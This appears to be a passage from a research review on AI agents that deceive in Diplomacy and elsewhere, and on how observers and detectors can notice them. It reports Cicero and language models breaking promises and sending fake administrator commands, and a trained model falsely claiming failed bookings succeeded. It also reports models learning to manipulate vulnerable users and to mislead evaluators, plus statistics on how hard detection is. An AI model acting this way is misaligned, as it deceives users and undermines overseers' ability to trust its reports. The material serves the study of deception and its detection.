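A transcript is enough to decide the first of these. The last two require a record of the moves Cicero was planning at the time and of how its value filter scored the alternative messages. If the record showed that Cicero was planning to attack and that the promise scored higher because it kept England's units away, the reply about replanning would fail. Without such a record, the case shows that Cicero misled England but not that it planned to.

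People also make promises sincerely and then break them. Experts in a study by Wongkamjan and colleagues judged 16 of 1,611 messages sent by people to be lies, but the senders had marked only three of those 16 as lies. In one example, France agreed to keep Burgundy clear, marked the message as truthful and then moved there. By the standard of intent, that player did not lie when writing the message, and the same standard should apply to Cicero when its plan changed after it sent a message.

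The allowance does not make the promise more reliable for the listener. Cicero's designers could have made its promises more reliable by having it send a correction whenever it dropped a promised move.

Cicero's explanations for its moves may also be unreliable. When Russia asked why Cicero had broken their agreement, Cicero replied that it had expected Russia to attack first. The dialogue model receives the planned moves but not the reasons for them, so it may have made this up. The planner might have forecast such an attack, but then the answer would have been true only by luck.

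Cicero gave England a false belief through messages in ordinary English, which is a reason to call its behavior deception. A commenter quoted in *On the Diplomacy AI* argues that behavior so closely tied to one game hardly deserves that name, and compares it to a computer opponent in the strategy game Civilization that breaks a peace treaty on a die roll. The objection is reasonable only as a warning against drawing conclusions about other settings.

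Judging by the 24 games, "largely honest" describes Cicero's individual messages better than "expert liar." Lewis's "never" is harder to defend, because Cicero's honesty depends on a dialogue model and a filter, and both make mistakes. Wongkamjan and colleagues logged the intents behind Cicero's messages, so a similar study could distinguish promises that were false when Cicero made them from promises it later dropped.

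### Language models without an anchor

Newer Diplomacy agents often work without Cicero's planner. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) presents software that describes the board in words, so that general-purpose language models can negotiate and give orders without any training in the game. These models have learned from a great deal of human text, but nothing penalizes them for playing differently from human Diplomacy players.

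The researchers measured how often four of the models broke their promises, using eight games per model. Each model always played France. GPT-4o, another language model, identified promises in France's messages, and a second copy of GPT-4o compared them with France's next orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest average rate of broken promises, at 35.2 percent, and Kimi K2 had the highest, at 51.2 percent. The rates depended heavily on the type of promise.

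| Model | Not to attack | To stay neutral | To attack together | To support a unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9% | 10.4% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3 | 34.1% | 25.3% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| Mistral Small | 28.7% | 23.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 49.3% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

Duffy and colleagues call these betrayal rates and suggest that models break the promises that would most limit their freedom. Incompetence could also explain much of this pattern. Promises to support a unit or join an attack require correct orders, while a player can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing. The game rejected between 6 and 14 percent of the models' orders as invalid, and they had particular trouble with support orders. The judges also counted failures to act as broken promises. In a check of 50 messages, the judges agreed with each other 84 percent of the time, which is only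 moderate agreement after correcting for chance.

These rates are not directly comparable with Cicero's much lower 0.8 percent, because they are shares of promises, whereas Cicero's figure is a share of all messages, most of which contain no commitment. The opponents were also language models, not people.

In another experiment, the researchers told a model playing Turkey to win over six hostile players, all controlled by Mistral Small, and told it which method to use. Lies succeeded in 11 percent of cases. Lies and sincere apologies worked better than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness. A fake administrator command, which Turkey told the others they had to obey, succeeded 31 percent of the time. The experiment shows that Mistral Small is easy to fool, but it is weak evidence of how often a model would choose to lie, since the instructions told Turkey to do so.

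A model's reputation for deception is a poor substitute for such measurements. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) recounts an informal series of Diplomacy games among language models, held at the company Every. The organizers called OpenAI's o3 a "Master of Deception". Two of them, Duffy and Tyler Marques, also worked on *Democratizing Diplomacy*, but there o3 stayed on good terms with other players even as its army grew. It clearly beat Kimi K2 in games without messages but not in games with them, and Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3 was reluctant to take territory from its allies. They did not measure how often o3 broke its promises.

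All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. Comparing them with Cicero cannot show what a human anchor contributes, because the agents differ in almost everything else, including whether a planner chooses their moves. Cicero's relatively good record may not be due to its anchor, because its developers also took separate steps to make its messages honest. A fair test would keep the planner and the dialogue model fixed, vary only λ, and count how many promises the agent breaks.

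## Whether human-like manipulation is harder to notice

Even if an anchor leads to fewer broken promises, the remaining ones may become harder to notice. An observer might notice that a player is an AI, that an act is manipulative, or that outcomes consistently favor one side, without noticing the other two. For example, Cicero's average score was twice its opponents' in 40 games where they weren't told an AI was playing, but nobody seems to have realized during play that it was a program.

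Lopsided outcomes are weak evidence of manipulation, because skill produces them too. Diplodocus, for example, outscored most people without sending any messages. Confirming such a lead also takes many games, so someone who had played it three or four times could not have told its advantage from luck.

### KL divergence as a measure of detectability

KL divergence also measures how quickly an observer can tell an agent from a person. Suppose the observer knows both policies exactly, π for the agent and τ for people. After each move a, the observer adds ln(π(a)/τ(a)) to a running total. The total rises if the agent makes that move more often than people do, and falls if it makes the move less often. If the player is the agent, the total rises by an average of KL(π ‖ τ) per move, by the definition of KL divergence.

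The observer raises an alarm when the total reaches ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9. At that point, the moves so far are 1,000 times as likely under the agent's policy as under people's, and a real person would trigger the alarm at most once in 1,000 cases. Detecting the agent therefore takes roughly

n ≈ ln(1/false-alarm rate) / KL(π ‖ τ) moves.

Stein's lemma, a standard result in statistics, implies that no test can do much better over a long series of moves. The table applies the formula to the earlier example in which people attack an ally on 2 percent of turns.

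| λ | Attacks per 100 turns | KL per turn (nats) | Turns until detection | Attacks beyond the human rate by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 0.004 | about 1,750 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 0.02 | about 350 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 67 | 2.03 | 3 or 4 | 2 |

A stronger anchor reduces both the attacks and the statistical evidence of them. The evidence shrinks faster, so an agent with a stronger anchor can make more extra attacks before an observer detects it. This matters mainly to someone who watches for hundreds of turns. In a game of 14 turns, the agent with λ = 0.5 attacks 0.7 times on average, compared with 0.3 for a person. Its ally would much prefer it to an agent that attacks on two turns out of three, even if the second agent is detected much sooner. A website could still detect the agent with λ = 0.5 by combining records from about 25 games.

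Real observers know much less than this one, because they don't have the agent's policy and people differ from one another. An agent that attacks on 5 percent of turns may look like an aggressive person, and no number of observed moves can distinguish it from someone who really plays that way. *A doubly composite Chernoff-Stein lemma and its applications* (Lami, 2025) studies this harder problem, in which each side of the comparison is a set of possible distributions.

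The formula also assumes that the divergence is the same on every turn. In a real game it varies, and a single revealing move can provide more evidence than 20 ordinary ones. The formula is only a rough guide for a series as short as three or four moves. Even a low false-alarm rate can mislead if agents are rare. If one player in 1,000 is an agent, about half of all alarms will be false.

The test detects departures from human behavior, whether or not they are manipulative. In the earlier example, the agent that always admits its planned attacks diverges from people by 3.9 nats per message, so the observer identifies it after about two messages. An agent that deceives its neighbors exactly as often as people do has a divergence of zero, so the test never detects it.

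### The argument for concealment

The argument that anchoring conceals manipulation starts from the claim that people grow suspicious mainly when a partner does something odd. Diplomacy provides some evidence for this. BRBot's senseless offers of support struck an expert as duplicitous, and people suspected Cicero more often than each other despite its better record.

The next premise is that an anchor removes odd behavior first. The KL penalty does this if λ is large enough, but Diplodocus and Cicero used values too small to remove much of it for most of their own moves.

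Manipulation that looks ordinary must also remain possible and still benefit the agent, which is true in Diplomacy but much less so in Hanabi. If partners retaliate when they notice a trick, training will favor tricks they don't notice, even if the agent isn't trying to hide anything.

If all this is right, people will notice a smaller share of an anchored agent's deceptive acts, but they may still miss fewer in total if the agent deceives them less often. Suppose an agent without an anchor deceives its partner 30 times and the partner notices half, so 15 deceptions go unnoticed. If an anchored agent deceives its partner only five times and the partner notices one in ten, an average of 4.5 go unnoticed. The anchored agent would have to deceive its partner at least 17 times before more than 15 went unnoticed on average.

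### The case that strange manipulation is harder to notice

People have long experience with human deceit. They compare stories, distrust offers that seem too generous and remember who lied to them. An agent that deceives as people do has to get past these defenses, while an unfamiliar strategy may succeed because nobody knows what to look for. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes how Diplodocus repeatedly found strategies that experienced players would usually avoid. It often abandoned areas that people consider vital to push into ones that were easier to defend, which an opponent could easily mistake for a blunder. Dezfouli's adversary exploited the timing of rewards, which few people would think to check.

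The premise that people have learned defenses against human manipulation is weak, at least for spotting lies, since players missed most of each other's lies in the 24 games with Cicero. Their defenses may work better after an ally attacks, since they can then stop trusting that ally, whether or not the attack looked human.

The premise about unfamiliar strategies is more convincing, but it concerns whether people understand an act, not whether they find it odd. Other players could see Diplodocus's retreats on the board, and a program that compared them with records of human play could have flagged them as unusual. This kind of statistical monitoring works best against strange behavior, while a partner without it may miss both familiar lies and unfamiliar tricks.

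### When people know that a partner is an AI

Recognizing an AI can change how people treat it, even if it behaves well. In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019), 698 people played at least 50 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each is tempted to defect. Half played with another person and half with a learning program. The researchers told some in each group the truth about their partner and the others the opposite.

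The program was good at maintaining cooperation. It rewarded cooperation, tentatively forgave lapses and punished prolonged defection. People cooperated with it in 46 percent of rounds, compared with 41 percent when their partner was a person. But they cooperated about ten percentage points less when they believed they were playing with a bot, which eliminated the program's advantage. The belief had this effect even when the partner was a person. Fifty rounds of experience did not remove the bias. Telling another 190 people that they would probably do better if they treated the bot like a human made no difference.

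The researchers told participants whether their partner was a bot, so the experiment does not measure how well people recognize bots. It does show that knowing a partner is a bot can make people warier without making them better at judging its behavior. It also shows that disclosure can make people cooperate less with an agent, which gives designers a reason not to disclose.

Disclosing an agent's persuasive intent may protect people better than disclosing that it is an AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,500 people talked with a chatbot about policy. One group first saw a label identifying it as an AI, another saw a statement about its persuasive intent, and the third saw neither. In the third group, 98 percent knew afterwards that they had talked with a chatbot, compared with 99 percent in each of the other groups, so the label could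 add little. Disclosing the intent did reduce persuasion, although only 79 percent of those who saw the statement remembered it.

People may also recognize manipulation and still go along with it. *AI Watchdog* (2026), which tests a tool for detecting manipulative tactics in conversations, therefore separately measures how often people flag a tactic and how often they choose the option the tactic is meant to promote. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, all participants talk with the same manipulative agent, but only some see warnings.

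### Manipulation that averages hide

An agent can also treat most people well and manipulate only the few who are susceptible. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, on positive and negative ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told the model they were tempted by something harmful, such as drug use. Only vulnerable users, whose descriptions suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, gave it good ratings for encouraging them. Even when just 2 percent of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

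A test that averages over all users will barely detect harmful replies that go only to vulnerable users. If the rate of harmful replies to these users rose from 0 to 100 percent, the overall rate would rise by only 2 points. This model's scores did not differ from the original model's on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

Average KL divergence can also hide manipulation that targets a few users. If a model diverges by 5 nats per conversation with the 2 percent of users who are vulnerable, and not at all with the rest, the average is 0.1 nats. An observer would need about 70 randomly chosen conversations to detect the change, but only one or two with vulnerable users. Designers looking for this kind of manipulation should therefore examine conversations with the people most likely to be susceptible.

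Williams and colleagues also found that removing obvious manipulation can encourage a subtler kind. In another setting, the model tried to book a trip for a user but the booking tool failed. Since users gave bad ratings when the model mentioned the error, it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. The researchers then used a second language model to remove conversations it judged harmful from the training data. The first model stopped lying about bookings, but learned to talk users out of booking at all. For example, it asked whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather, which a human travel agent might also ask.

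This fits the claim that removing conspicuous tricks can leave ordinary-looking ones. However, the filter removed conversations because they seemed harmful, not because they differed from human behavior, so it did not work like an anchor. The filter also reduced harmful behavior in many tests. Language models played all the users, so the experiment shows what training can produce but not how often real people would fail to notice it.

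### Evaluators who approve wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one model to imitate existing answers and arguments about long texts, and another to imitate correct programs. They then trained both further with rewards meant to approximate human approval. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten programmers had ten minutes to judge each program. The table shows the share of wrong outputs that the evaluators and programmers accepted as correct.

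| Task and source of reward | Before further training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Before the further training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were often inconsistent or relied on irrelevant evidence, which made them easy to reject. Afterwards, the arguments were more coherent and the invented evidence was more convincing. The model's programs became harder to read, and even wrong ones could pass the few tests that evaluators wrote. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the later programs than on the earlier ones, so they were not careless.

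It is unclear how much of this would happen with better training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original study's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that the training program cut the texts so short that 86 to 88 percent of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was never given the texts, so it could reward an answer only for sounding right. When they repeated one of the question-answering experiments with full texts and a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent, whereas the original training had not improved it.

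Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluations. Those evaluations still show that people under time pressure often miss well-presented errors, but they are weak evidence that ordinary training makes models produce more such errors. Wen and colleagues did not vary how close the models stayed to the behavior they first imitated, so the experiment cannot show whether staying closer would have made the errors easier or harder to notice.

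They also tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It was almost perfect at recognizing flawed programs from a model that other researchers had trained to write them, but it did little better than chance on programs from Wen's model. A detector that catches deliberately planted deception may therefore not catch deception that emerges during training.

### Detectors for deceptive offers

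A detector can look for what makes a lie profitable instead of for unusual behavior. *Should I Trust You?* describes one that does this for proposals in Diplomacy. Suppose Germany asks France to make a certain move and promises a move of its own in return. The detector uses Cicero's estimates of future scores to calculate three quantities:

- **Bait** is how much France gains by following the proposal instead of its own plan, if Germany keeps its promise.
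- **Switch** is how much France loses if it follows the proposal and Germany breaks its promise.
- **Edge** is how much a Germany that breaks its promise gains from France following the proposal instead of its own plan.

If Germany keeps its promise, France might expect a score of 0.22 with its own plan and 0.30 if it follows the proposal, so the bait is 0.08. If France follows the proposal and Germany betrays it, France's score falls to 0.12, so the switch is 0.18. If the betrayal gives Germany 0.28 when France follows the proposal and 0.20 when it does not, the edge is 0.08. A neural network uses these three values and the wording of the message to judge whether the proposal is deceptive. None of the values depends on how rarely people make such offers, so even a perfectly human-like lie can produce high ones.

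The researchers tested the detector on 1,000 messages, 80 of them lies, and compared it with an older neural network and with Llama 3.1, a small language model they used in two ways.

| Method | Flagged messages that were lies | Lies found |
|---|---|---|
| New detector | 95% | 24% |
| Older network | 26% | 17% |
| Llama, judging the message directly | 10% | 55% |
| Llama, comparing promises with predicted moves | 15% | 7% |

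Lies were more common in the test sample than in the full collection, where senders marked only 4.9 percent of messages as lies. At that rate, a player receives about ten lies in a game of 206 messages. The new detector would find two or three of them and raise a false alarm about once in five games. Llama's direct judgments would find five or six but raise almost 90 false alarms per game, so players would soon ignore its alarms.

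The 95 percent figure is uncertain because the detector flagged only 20 of the 1,000 messages. In a larger collection that included games with Cicero, it flagged 1.4 percent of messages, and human reviewers confirmed 73 percent of these as deceptive. The researchers have not yet tested whether the detector's warnings help people during a game.

The detector's main weakness is that it needs an explicit proposal. Of the 61 lies it missed, 41 contained no proposal that the program could extract. Players can also deceive by making false excuses or pretending to be loyal, which may prepare for a betrayal several turns later. Correcting the extracted proposals by hand raised the share of lies found, but only to 30 percent.

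Detecting lies from the wording of a conversation remains difficult. *Looking Into The Past* (2026) reports tests of a language model on 480 messages from Avalon, a game in which players hide their roles. The model classified between 51 and 55 percent of the messages correctly, depending on which of five prompts it was given. Half of the messages were deceptive, so guessing would have achieved 50 percent. Training data is also a problem, because lies are rare and the other messages may not all be truthful. *PU-Lie* (2025) therefore trains a detector on known lies and treats the remaining messages as unlabeled.

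Detectors for AI players could also use evidence that is unavailable for people, such as a record of the agent's planned moves. With logs from many games, they would also find small biases that no single opponent could detect. Testing whether people are less likely to notice human-like manipulation requires a separate experiment. Researchers could show people equal numbers of deceptive messages from agents with different anchor strengths, mixed with honest messages from the same agents, and compare how many deceptive and honest messages people flag for each agent.
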